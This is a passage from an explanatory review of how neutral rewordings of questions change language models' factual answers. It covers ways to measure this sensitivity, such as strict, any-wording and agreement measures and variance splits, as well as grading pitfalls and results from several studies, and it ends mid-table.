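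Listeners also draw information from a speaker's choice of wording. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water between the two and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". When asked for a half-empty cup, people more often chose the glass that had started full. McKenzie and Nelson had found the same pattern in written studies in 2003, with medical treatments as well as cups. A patient who hears about a treatment's "mortality rate" rather than its "survival rate" may therefore be reasonable to suspect that it is deadlier than usual. Sher and McKenzie don't extend this defence to every framing effect, and they say the evidence is too sparse for choices between a sure outcome and a gamble.

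### How far the argument reaches for matters of fact

If a reasonable listener can respond differently to equivalent wordings, perhaps a model can too, but this argument depends on the speaker knowing something the listener doesn't. The person who described the die had seen it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether vitamin C prevents colds usually wants to find out, so the wording is good evidence of what that person believes but not of whether vitamin C works.

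Even poor evidence can be worth something, because people's beliefs have some connection to the truth. Suppose people who ask whether vitamin C prevents colds are twice as likely to add "I'm sure it does" if it really does. A model that was 95% confident in "no" should then drop to about 90% and still answer "no". A model that was only 55% confident should drop to about 38% and switch to "yes". That switch would be defensible, but only if both replies made clear how unsure the model was. Even these shifts are too large if the asker's confidence comes from popular claims that the model has already met in training, as it probably does, because the model would be counting the same claims twice.

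Neutral rewordings give a model much less evidence about the answer. It is hard to see why people would write "regular use of vitamin C" rather than "taking vitamin C regularly" more often if the vitamin worked.

Recent research on people suggests that a listener can notice what a wording implies without accepting it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys do equally well at math. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which makes boys the standard of comparison, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Everyone then chose which group was naturally more skilled. Among people who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

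People who were better at working out such implications were more likely to choose the group that the sentence implied was better. That supports Sher and McKenzie's view that framing effects come from understanding language well. But understanding the language well didn't make the resulting beliefs accurate, since the report had said that the two groups performed equally. In a second experiment, which used groups with no stereotype about their math ability, citing the sentences did not weaken the effect. People seem to reject an implication when they have a reason to, and the results of the vitamin C trials are such a reason for a model that has learned them.

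Wording has a more legitimate role in showing what the person means. *On glasses half full or half empty* argues that the dispute over framing is first about interpretation and then about rationality, because nobody can judge a choice before settling how the person understood the options. Similarly, a model answering a factual question may use every word to work out whether "vitamin C colds" is about prevention or treatment. Once it has settled on prevention, the wording gives it little reason to change the answer.

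### Factual content and manner

When two wordings of a question mean the same thing, the replies should make the same factual claim with the same degree of certainty. "Trials show it doesn't prevent colds for most people" and "it probably doesn't, but the evidence is unclear" reach the same conclusion but would leave a reader with different levels of confidence. If only the wording of the question changed, one of those replies misstates the evidence.

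Replies can differ in tone, length, technical detail and the misconception they address. Someone who asks "how much" needs to hear that no dose is known to work for ordinary people, while someone who mentions Linus Pauling may need to hear that later trials didn't support his claims. Replies that differed in these ways would suit their readers better, and a test that penalised the differences would reward models for being rigid.

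Detail is the hardest of these to separate from content. A reply could say only that vitamin C shortens colds and halved marathon runners' risk of catching them. Both statements are true, but many readers would conclude that they should take it to avoid colds. A practical check is whether readers of the two replies would give the same answer, with about the same confidence, if a friend asked whether vitamin C prevents colds.

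### How researchers check sameness

Studies of wording often use thousands of rewordings, too many for people to read, so researchers rely largely on software to check them. Faghih and colleagues put each rewording through three automatic checks.

The first is a word-overlap filter, which divides the number of words that two questions share by the length of the shorter one and rejects pairs that score 0.8 or above. The neutral form of the vitamin C question has seven words and shares four with its neutral rewording ("does", "vitamin", "C" and "colds"), so the rewording scores 0.57 and passes. The filter removes near copies, which would make a test too easy. It can't detect a change of meaning, so it also passes "Can vitamin C cure a cold?", which asks something different.

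Next, a judge model assesses whether the two questions could replace each other. Its instructions combine all three standards: whether the questions "imply the same thing", "carry the same assumptions" and can "be both answered the same way". The last check uses an entailment model, a smaller program that estimates how likely one text is to imply another. The rewording has to score at least 0.75 in both directions. Questions are an awkward input for such a model because they don't normally assert anything.

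Faghih and colleagues then had five people judge whether the questions in about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". The raters agreed with the software on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and on 96.9% from SimpleQA, which has short factual questions. Agreement was 94.6% for competition mathematics and 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with more numbers and conditions that could be changed by mistake in a rewording. Campese and Lauriola checked 300 English and Italian rewordings by hand and judged about 95% equivalent.

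The error rate depends heavily on which model writes the rewordings. Yu and colleagues had several models reword questions from TruthfulQA, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It accepted 64.7% of the rewordings by Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and 98.7% of those by Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B mostly made conservative changes or near copies, and its rewordings scored 0.48 for variety, compared with 0.90 for the small model's. A larger model can produce rewordings that are both varied and usually accepted. DeepSeek-V3's own scored 0.88 for variety, and it accepted 96.4% of them.

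Yu and colleagues also compared judges on rewordings from the model they trained. Three judge models accepted between 83.7% and 87.5%, and human raters accepted 83% of a sample of 500 pairs. Judges with similar totals can still disagree about which pairs to accept. If one judge accepts 87.5% of the same pairs and another accepts 83%, they disagree on between 4.5% and 29.5% of them.

### How missed changes of meaning inflate sensitivity

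Suppose a rewording asks whether vitamin C "helps with" colds and the judge model lets it through. A model that answers no to the neutral form and "yes, slightly" to the rewording is right both times, but the test records a changed answer and blames the wording. If *e* is the share of rewordings that really ask something else, *s* is how often the recorded result changes on genuine rewordings, and *d* is how often it changes on the faulty ones, the measured rate is

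$$m = (1-e)\,s + e\,d$$

Suppose 5% of rewordings are faulty and half of those change the result. A model whose results change on 2% of valid rewordings would then have a measured rate of 4.4%, and a model with a true rate of 15% would have a measured rate of about 16.8%. The faulty rewordings more than double the first model's measured sensitivity but raise the second's only slightly.

Faghih and colleagues' results fit this pattern. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged their rewordings, so it could have missed its own mistakes. When they also required approval from GPT-5, human agreement on GSM8K rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions on which a model's result for the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings.

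| Model tested | GPT-4.1-mini as only judge | GPT-5 must also approve |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

The stricter check removed about a third of GPT-4.1's apparent sensitivity and half of GPT-4.1-mini's, but made little difference to the weaker models. Some of the drop may have come from GPT-5 rejecting rewordings that were equivalent but unusual. Having fewer rewordings doesn't explain the drop by itself. GPT-5 cut the average number per question from 8.44 to 7.30, while another judge, GPT-5.4-mini, cut it to 4.37, yet the apparent sensitivity of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini fell further with GPT-5.

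Small error rates also add up when a test uses many rewordings of each question. If 7.6% of the GSM8K rewordings were faulty and the faults fell at random, about half of all questions would have at least one faulty rewording (1 − 0.924^8.44). With GPT-5 as a second judge, the share would be about one in six. Both figures would be lower if faults cluster in the harder questions, as they probably do, and human raters make mistakes too. But faulty rewordings are a particular problem for any score that requires a correct answer in every wording.

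Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds because real users phrase questions in more varied ways than the study's rewordings do. The point about variety is fair, but any rewording that changed a question's meaning without being caught raises the figures, so they may not be lower bounds.

Kostić and colleagues told a model to replace words with synonyms but keep technical terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from the MMLU benchmark, the model still changed the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", to "Ladder of necessities". The original phrase is the name of a theory, and a student who knew the theory well might not recognise it from the new wording. Synonym changes lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 7.72 percentage points, compared with 1.64 for changes of sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues describe no human check of the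 rewordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the larger drop came from altered technical terms.

The risk is even greater when researchers search for rewordings that cause errors. Yu and colleagues reward their model for a rewording that the judge accepts and that leads to a wrong answer. A rewording that changes the question can still earn the full reward if the judge accepts it and the answer is wrong, so training may favour the kinds of faulty rewording that the judge misses. Their human raters checked a random sample of rewordings, but faulty ones should be more common among those that caused errors. Suppose 5% of accepted rewordings are faulty and 80% of these produce a wrong answer, compared with 20% of the sound ones. Faulty rewordings would then account for about 17% of the recorded failures. The raters would learn more by checking pairs on which the answer changed than by checking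 a random sample.

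## How to measure wording sensitivity

A test with many questions and several wordings of each produces a grid of right and wrong answers, which the researcher has to reduce to a few numbers. The same grid can make a model look steady or erratic, depending on which measure the researcher chooses.

### The main measures

Suppose a researcher asks a model five factual questions, A to E, and words each one in the same four neutral ways, for example by changing the verb or reordering the clauses. The researcher records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

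| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share correct | Chance that two different wordings agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| All questions | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 67% |

B, C and D each get correct answers under some wordings and incorrect answers under others. The column totals don't show this because every wording scores 60%.

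Let *n* be the number of questions, *k* the number of wordings, and *c* the number of wordings in which the model answers question *q* correctly. These numbers define three kinds of accuracy.

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_q c_q \qquad \text{strict} = \frac{\#\{q : c_q = k\}}{n} \qquad \text{any-wording} = \frac{\#\{q : c_q \geq 1\}}{n}$$

Average accuracy is 12 out of 20, or 60%, which is the chance that a random question in a random wording gets a correct answer. Strict accuracy is 20%, because only A is answered correctly in all four wordings. Any-wording accuracy is 80%, because only E is never answered correctly. A user could benefit from that 80% only by already knowing which of the conflicting answers to believe.

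The share of questions with conflicting answers is 60% here. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this share "ambiguity". When the grid contains only ones and zeros, it equals any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy:

$$\text{conflict} = \frac{\#\{q : 0 < c_q < k\}}{n} = \text{any-wording} - \text{strict}$$

Ganesh and colleagues compare the answers themselves, so a model that names two different wrong drugs also counts as conflicting, even though both answers score 0. Faghih and colleagues label answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under those labels, Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, gave conflicting results on 47% of SimpleQA questions while getting about 1% right. Most of those conflicts must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, which is less serious than a right answer turning wrong.

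A flip rate takes one wording as the original and asks how often the others change the result. It needs a direction:

$$P(\text{reworded wrong} \mid \text{original right}) \qquad P(\text{reworded right} \mid \text{original wrong})$$

With wording 1 as the original, the model answers A, B and C correctly, and 2 of its 9 replies to their rewordings are wrong, a flip rate of 22%. It answers D and E incorrectly, and 2 of its 6 replies to their rewordings are right, a flip rate of 33%. Faghih and colleagues instead compare the original answer with the majority answer, so one differing reply out of three doesn't count as a flip. If the majority is taken over the three rewordings, B and C stay correct despite one wrong reply each, and the first rate drops to zero. D becomes correct, so the second rate rises to 50%.

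Reporting how often answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right also helps address the common suspicion that models have memorised published benchmark questions. If they have, they should do better on the original wording than on other wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording also changed many answers from wrong to right, which they argue memorisation alone can't explain.

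The last basic measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same result. For two different wordings it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_q \frac{\binom{c_q}{2} + \binom{k-c_q}{2}}{\binom{k}{2}}$$

which gives 67% in the example. Faghih and colleagues draw the two wordings independently, so the same wording can come up twice and agree with itself. On their definition the model would score 75%. Anyone comparing two studies should check which version each one used.

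Conflict and agreement can both be measured without an answer key, by comparing the replies with each other. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Sanvito and colleagues (2025) propose a sensitivity measure for classification tasks that doesn't need an answer key either. A company could use a similar measure on its customers' questions, whose correct answers nobody has written down.

### Splitting the variance

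These measures count how many questions have a problem. Splitting the variance helps to show where the problem comes from. Each entry in the grid is the overall average plus an effect of the question, an effect of the wording, and whatever is particular to that question in that wording, which statisticians call the interaction:

$$y_{qw} = \mu + a_q + b_w + (ab)_{qw}$$

The total variance of ones and zeros with an average of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The questions score 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and their average squared distance from 0.6 is 0.115. The wordings all score 0.6, so they contribute nothing. The remaining 0.125, or 52% of the total, is the interaction between question and wording.

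Suppose instead that the model answered A to D correctly in the first three wordings and incorrectly in the fourth, and always got E wrong. Average accuracy would still be 60%, but wording would contribute 0.12, questions 0.09 and the interaction only 0.03. A researcher could then advise people not to use the fourth wording. The researcher couldn't give such advice for the original grid, because each wording there helps on some questions and hurts on others.

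*Brittlebench* adds the wording effect and the interaction, and reports the sum as a share of the total variance, called the "brittleness" score. The original grid would score 52%. The score needs careful interpretation when a model is very accurate. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right in half of their wordings. Its total variance is so small that those two questions raise its brittleness to just over 50%, about the same as for a model that gives conflicting answers to 60% of questions.

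Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), finds that the interaction dominates in real models too. Sadrieh tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters, after various kinds of fine-tuning, on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 templates, or ways of phrasing the task. The measure compares the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the average of the same gap calculated for each example.

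$$\text{interaction fraction} = 1 - \frac{\text{gap between best and worst template overall}}{\text{average gap within each example}}$$

The fraction averaged 54%. It would be zero if the same template were best everywhere and the same one worst. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test where a few templates did badly on nearly everything, it averaged about 15%. The overall fraction was lower in the 8-billion-parameter models, though in the Llama family it fell only from 57% to 53%.

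The 54% isn't a share of variance, so it can't be compared with the 52% from the grid. The grid would score 100% by Sadrieh's formula, because its wordings have equal overall scores. Random variation in replies also raises the measure, because it widens the gaps within examples but mostly averages out over a dataset. Sadrieh's main score, Rouge-L, measures how much of the reference text reappears in the reply, so a correct answer in different words can score lower. The tasks are also mostly about language and common sense rather than facts. The finding is good evidence that a ranking of templates misses a lot, but weaker evidence of how much it misses for factual questions.

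*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a much smaller figure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, everything involving the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the questions. But that variance is the uncertainty in a model's average score, and interactions between prompts and questions largely cancel when a researcher averages over many questions. Wording can therefore have little effect on the average score but still greatly affect the answer someone gets about vitamin C.

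Survey researchers separate similar components in people's answers. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design in 1959. In this design, people answer questions on several topics, such as trust in parliament, the police and the courts, in more than one format per topic. A person who gives higher ratings in one format whatever the topic shows a method effect. Variation with no pattern counts as unreliability. The Survey Quality Predictor, a program based on many such experiments, uses a new question's features to estimate how much of the variation in answers will reflect what people really think.

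A model that agreed whenever a question ended in "right?" would show a method effect, because the habit would appear across topics. If its answer changed between "taking" and "use of" only for vitamin C, that would look more like unreliability. The grid of five questions has only one reply in each cell, so it can't separate an interaction from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmark design, uses three runs for this reason.

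With repeated runs, the correction is simple. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *p* in wording *a* and a different probability in wording *b*. Replies to different wordings disagree more often than replies to the same wording, and the difference is

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = (p_a - p_b)^2$$

In the earlier example, a rewording lowered the probability of "No" from 70% to 45%. Replies to the two wordings disagree 52% of the time, but only about 6 percentage points of that come from the wording.

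Repeating a question in the same words does not measure how sensitive a model is to wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners, points out that the quirks of a particular prompt and model stay the same from run to run. High agreement between runs is therefore not evidence of how the model would respond to other prompts.

### How scores depend on the number of wordings

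Strict accuracy can only fall as a researcher adds wordings, and any-wording accuracy can only rise. If a model answers each wording correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the two scores are

$$\text{strict} = p^k \qquad \text{any-wording} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Number of wordings | Any-wording accuracy of a guesser who is right 10% of the time | Strict accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time |
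|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 2 | 19% | 90% |
| 6 | 47% | 74% |
| 12 | 72% | 54% |

With twelve wordings, the guesser's any-wording accuracy is well above the good model's strict accuracy. Real replies are not independent, so the table shows an extreme. At the other extreme, a model that always answers the same 95% of questions correctly and always misses the other 5% scores 95% on both measures for any number of wordings. How fast strict accuracy falls as wordings are added therefore shows whether the errors are scattered or concentrated in a few questions.

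Guessing is a problem for the common reading of any-wording accuracy as a measure of "latent knowledge", meaning facts that a model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Faghih and colleagues read it this way. They argue that a correct answer is very unlikely to come from luck, because a question such as the capital of France has thousands of possible answers. Their argument is reasonable for an obscure name or date that the model gets right in several wordings. It is much weaker when the model has narrowed the answer to a handful of candidates, and it fails for a yes-or-no question. If a model is asked in six wordings whether vitamin C prevents colds and guesses at random each time, it has a 98% chance of being right at least once.

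The same reasoning is also too permissive, because if one correct reply shows that a model knows a fact, one incorrect reply should show that it "knows" the corresponding falsehood. A better test of latent knowledge would sample the original wording as many times as there are rewordings and credit rewording only with the additional correct answers. Faghih and colleagues describe repeated sampling as complementary to their approach but don't make this comparison.

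Unequal numbers of wordings can distort a comparison within a single study too. Checks of meaning throw out more rewordings of some questions than of others, so a question with twelve surviving wordings has more chances to produce a conflict than one with four. The remedy is to calculate what each question would have scored with a common number of wordings, *m*. For a question with *c* correct answers in *k* wordings, the chance that *m* randomly chosen wordings are all correct is

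$$\frac{\binom{c}{m}}{\binom{k}{m}}$$

In the worked example, using two wordings per question instead of four would give, on average, a strict accuracy of 43%, an any-wording accuracy of 77% and a conflict rate of 33%. The agreement between two different wordings would stay at 67%. Agreement is the safest of these measures for comparing studies because its expected value doesn't depend on *k*, though it is less vivid than a count of conflicting questions.

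### Why consistency is not truth

The model gets question E in the example wrong in every wording, so its score never changes and E counts as a success on both agreement and conflict. Ganesh and colleagues therefore sort questions into stable and correct, stable and wrong, and unstable. They count a question as stable if two randomly chosen prompts get the same answer at least 80% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, this means that about 89% of the prompts have to get the same answer.

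By this standard, A is stable and correct, B, C and D are unstable, and E is stable and wrong if its wrong answers are all the same. The average accuracy of 60% consists of 20 points from A, which the model reliably gets right, and 40 points from B, C and D, where getting the right answer depends on the user's phrasing. Ganesh and colleagues would not credit the model with those 40 points. That may be too harsh on B, which the model gets right three times out of four, but the 60% score alone doesn't show that most of it depends on phrasing.

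One of their examples concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, while Llama3-8B changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options. Llama3-8B-Instruct would score higher on any measure of consistency, but its error is arguably more dangerous because a user who asked again would get the same answer and become more confident in it.

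Across 16 models and eight benchmarks, Ganesh and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could have very different mixtures of the three classes. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both about 35% accurate, but their ambiguity was 61% and 31%, respectively. On TruthfulQA, most errors were stable, as one would expect of popular misconceptions. These figures illustrate the measures better than they illustrate wording sensitivity, because the models are old, the researchers scored the options by the probability the model assigned to them, and the Med-HALT test changed the order of the options rather than the wording of the question.

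The distinction also matters for hallucination detectors, which are meant to flag a model's false statements. Ganesh and colleagues tested four, all based on some estimate of the model's uncertainty. For each model, they averaged each detector's scores for correct and for incorrect answers, then tested whether the two sets of averages differed across models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. Across the four detectors and three benchmarks, scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in 6 of 12. On TruthfulQA, all four detectors separated stable answers from unstable ones, but none separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

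Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such detectors pick up inconsistency rather than error. The TruthfulQA results support this well. On the other two benchmarks, however, most of the detectors registered some difference between right and wrong answers. A significance test on 16 averages also doesn't show how well a detector would judge a single reply. The explanation is still convincing, because a detector that measures only the model's own uncertainty can't detect a misconception when that uncertainty is low.

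Accuracy and consistency can even change in opposite directions. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, more answers became stable and correct, but many stable errors became unstable, largely because different wordings retrieved different documents. If a model goes from always answering a question wrong to sometimes answering it right, it has become more accurate but less consistent.

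Newer models can also be stable and wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene data and asked each ten times for the top 20 genes in a borderline range. Each model returned the same list every time. Gemini's list matched the statistical reference exactly, GPT-5.2's overlapped with it slightly, and Claude's didn't overlap at all. Claude also gave identical lists for two versions of another prompt, while Gemini's two lists had almost nothing in common. The two versions stressed different criteria, so Gemini's change may have been partly justified. A fault in the set-up may also explain Claude's scores, since it scored zero even on a simple filtering task that the other two completed perfectly.

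### The dispute over rigid grading

All of these measures depend on marking the replies correctly. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), one of the largest studies of prompt wording, compared 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of reworded instructions. Both scores and rankings changed a great deal. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. For two of their three benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues marked replies by exact string matching, which accepts a reply only if its text is identical to the reference answer. They acknowledged that this was "somewhat strict" but considered it fair.

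Exact matching, like checking only the first word of a reply, can make a model appear sensitive to wording when it isn't. If one wording tends to produce short replies and another full sentences, exact matching will record a change in accuracy even though the replies state the same facts.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. The rigid method either extracted an answer by fixed rules or, for multiple-choice questions, skipped the written reply and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. In the other method, a judge model saw the question, reference answer and reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as the reference.

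The grading method made a large difference in some cases. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid grading, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Model rankings also became more stable on most benchmarks. In the table below, a rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template. The last column comes from a separate check, in which people graded one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark in all 12 templates.

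| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid grading | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions whose correctness changed, human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 12% |

MATH is an exception. Its rule-based grader recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and gave nearly the same result as the judge. So the problem is with graders that ignore meaning, and well-designed rules can avoid it.

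The last column is also the best argument against the paper's broader claim that templates have little effect. Hua and colleagues support this claim by emphasising that 73% of questions got the same verdict in all 12 templates. But the other 27% changed between correct and incorrect under human grading, with deterministic decoding. Average accuracy hardly moved because changes in the two directions cancelled out, as they do in the grid of five questions.

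A weakness of the 27% figure is that it depends on the number of templates. If each reply to an otherwise stable question had an independent 2.6% chance of a wrong mark, 12 templates would produce a conflict on about 27% of questions. The same data could therefore fit the less alarming description that about one reply in forty is out of line. The mistake could be the model's or the grader's, but several people graded each reply and usually agreed, so grading errors probably explain only part of the figure. Some templates also changed the answer format, so not all of the effect comes from wording.

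Faghih and colleagues give a more direct reply because they reworded the questions themselves and graded the answers by meaning. Four judge models labelled each answer to a factual question, and a label counted only if at least three agreed, including both GPT models. Conflicts were still common, occurring on 21% of TruthfulQA questions for GPT-4.1, for example. However, GPT-4.1's results cover only 405 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions in the sample, presumably because the judges couldn't agree on the others. If those questions had the vaguest answers, leaving them out could bias the result, though it isn't clear in which direction.

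Judge models make their own errors and can be sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that individual verdicts changed when the researchers rephrased the grading instructions, even though the overall correlations looked stable. Instructions that were closer in meaning didn't produce more consistent verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items for testing judges, warns that a judge that makes the same mistakes under both versions of its instructions gets a perfect score for stability. The choice of judge can matter more than its instructions. In the safety test in *Hidden Measurement Error*, differences between judge models accounted for about 44% of the variance in the average score, while the direct effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

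Rigid grading probably explains many of the largest swings in average accuracy, especially in studies that scored multiple-choice options by probability. It doesn't explain why answers to individual questions still switch between right and wrong when people, or several judges, grade them by meaning.

### A minimum protocol

A credible test of neutral rewording needs at least the following.

1. Choose the questions and wordings before seeing any results, and check that the wordings ask the same thing. Keep the system prompt, answer format and model settings fixed. Test leaning wordings separately, because an average over both kinds would describe neither.

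2. Use several hundred questions and the same number of wordings for each, or adjust the scores to a common number. With 500 questions and a conflict rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Extra wordings of the same questions do little to reduce it.

3. Ask each wording at least three times in identical form, even with deterministic decoding, and subtract the disagreement that appears without any rewording. With six wordings, this comes to 9,000 replies per model. *Hidden Measurement Error* found that many repeats add little to the precision of an average score, but a test of sensitivity needs a few of them to separate wording from chance.

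4. Grade by meaning, with at least two judge models from different developers. Have people check a random sample of replies and a larger sample of the questions on which the verdict changed. Grading some replies twice shows how often a judge contradicts itself.

5. Keep "incorrect" and "not attempted" apart. A model that declines to answer one wording and answers another correctly has a different fault from a model that states a falsehood.

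6. Report average, strict and any-wording accuracy together with the number of wordings, the agreement between pairs of wordings, and flips in both directions. Give the shares of questions that are stable and correct, stable and wrong, and unstable. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole questions, because replies to the same question are not independent.

7. Publish the full grid of results. Other researchers can then recalculate any of these measures, including for a smaller number of wordings, and look at the questions behind the conflicts.

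## How often neutral rewording changes a factual answer

Early studies found large effects, and Faghih and colleagues cite two of the best known. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that language models often gave inconsistent answers to reworded factual queries. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that trivial formatting changes could shift a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Hua and colleagues have since argued that crude scoring produced much of the sensitivity found in this kind of work. In recent tests that grade answers by meaning, average scores do hold fairly steady, but answers to individual questions are much less stable.

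### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues took 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. They gave several wordings of each question to 13 models, ranging from one with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Some rewordings changed only the vocabulary or the order of clauses, while others used a particular tone, such as formal, casual, polite or confident. A confident tone might hint at an answer, so a few rewordings may not be strictly neutral, although the instructions for rewording were not to change the question's assumptions.

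These are the results for GPT-4.1.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy across rewordings | Questions with conflicting grades | Chance that two random wordings get different grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% | 8% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 3% |

On SimpleQA, about 30% of the questions received conflicting grades, but accuracy moved by less than one percentage point because gains and losses cancelled out. GPT-4.1's majority answers lost 11.3% of the questions it had originally got right and gained 7.2% of the others. Because it had started with fewer right answers than wrong ones, the loss and the gain each came to just over 4% of all questions. The same happened with Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, on TruthfulQA. It scored 16.9% both on the original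 wording and by majority, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions.

One wording out of many is enough to create a conflict, so the 30% overstates how often users would notice one. The last column of the table is closer to their experience. If two people each picked a wording of a SimpleQA question at random, GPT-4.1's answers would get different grades about one time in seven. The grades include "not attempted", so some conflicts are between a wrong answer and no answer.

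In most of GPT-4.1's conflicts on SimpleQA, at least one of the answers seems to have been right. Its strict accuracy was 25.0% and its any-wording accuracy was 49.2%, so on about 24% of questions, whether it was right depended on the wording. The same subtraction for TruthfulQA gives 27%, but the paper reports conflicts on only 21% of questions. Because its tables aren't fully consistent, differences of a few points shouldn't carry much weight. Faghih and colleagues also don't report how often a second run with identical wording changed the grade, so some of the conflicts may come from rounding errors in the computation rather than from the rewording.

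The losses on school maths seem partly due to faulty rewordings. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for each of the 13 models, whether the model started at 63% or 95%. One would expect such an even loss if some rewordings had dropped or altered a number, and human raters rejected a larger share of rewordings from GSM8K than from the other benchmarks. The changes on TruthfulQA were not so even, ranging from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 2.9.

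The SimpleQA results show that the conflict rate is a poor way to compare models. In the last column, an answer counts as lost if the majority answer across rewordings was not correct.

| Model | Correct, original wording | Not attempted, original wording | Conflicting grades | Right answers lost on rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 11.7% | 29.7% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7% | 4.4% | 18.0% | 16.6% |
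| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 55.8% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 54.4% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.9% | 95.9% | 4.2% | 30.0% |

Llama-3.1 8B had the fewest conflicts because it declined to answer nearly every question. GPT-4.1-mini had fewer than GPT-4.1, but it was wrong on 80% of the questions, usually in every wording. Of the five models, GPT-4.1 kept the largest share of its right answers after rewording. Rewording also made some models decline more often. GPT-4o declined 56% of the questions in their original wording and 64% on average when reworded. A user who got no answer from GPT-4o would be worse off than one who got the right answer, but better off than one who got a false answer.

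*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) found conflicts about as often with multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 31,600 questions in three wordings each, with the options in eight orders, and Choi counted a wording as right only if the model chose correctly in all eight. The model was right in some wordings and wrong in others on 18% of the questions from MMLU, 16% from ARC, 30% from a test of common sense and 39% from a test of mathematics. These figures exaggerate the effect of wording, because one wrong answer caused by the order of the options could create a conflict.

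### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Larger models usually answer more consistently when a question is reworded, and written reasoning usually helps too, but neither helps reliably with obscure facts. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3 with and without a long chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the majority grade.

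| Model size (billions of parameters) | TruthfulQA, no reasoning | TruthfulQA, reasoning | SimpleQA, no reasoning | SimpleQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
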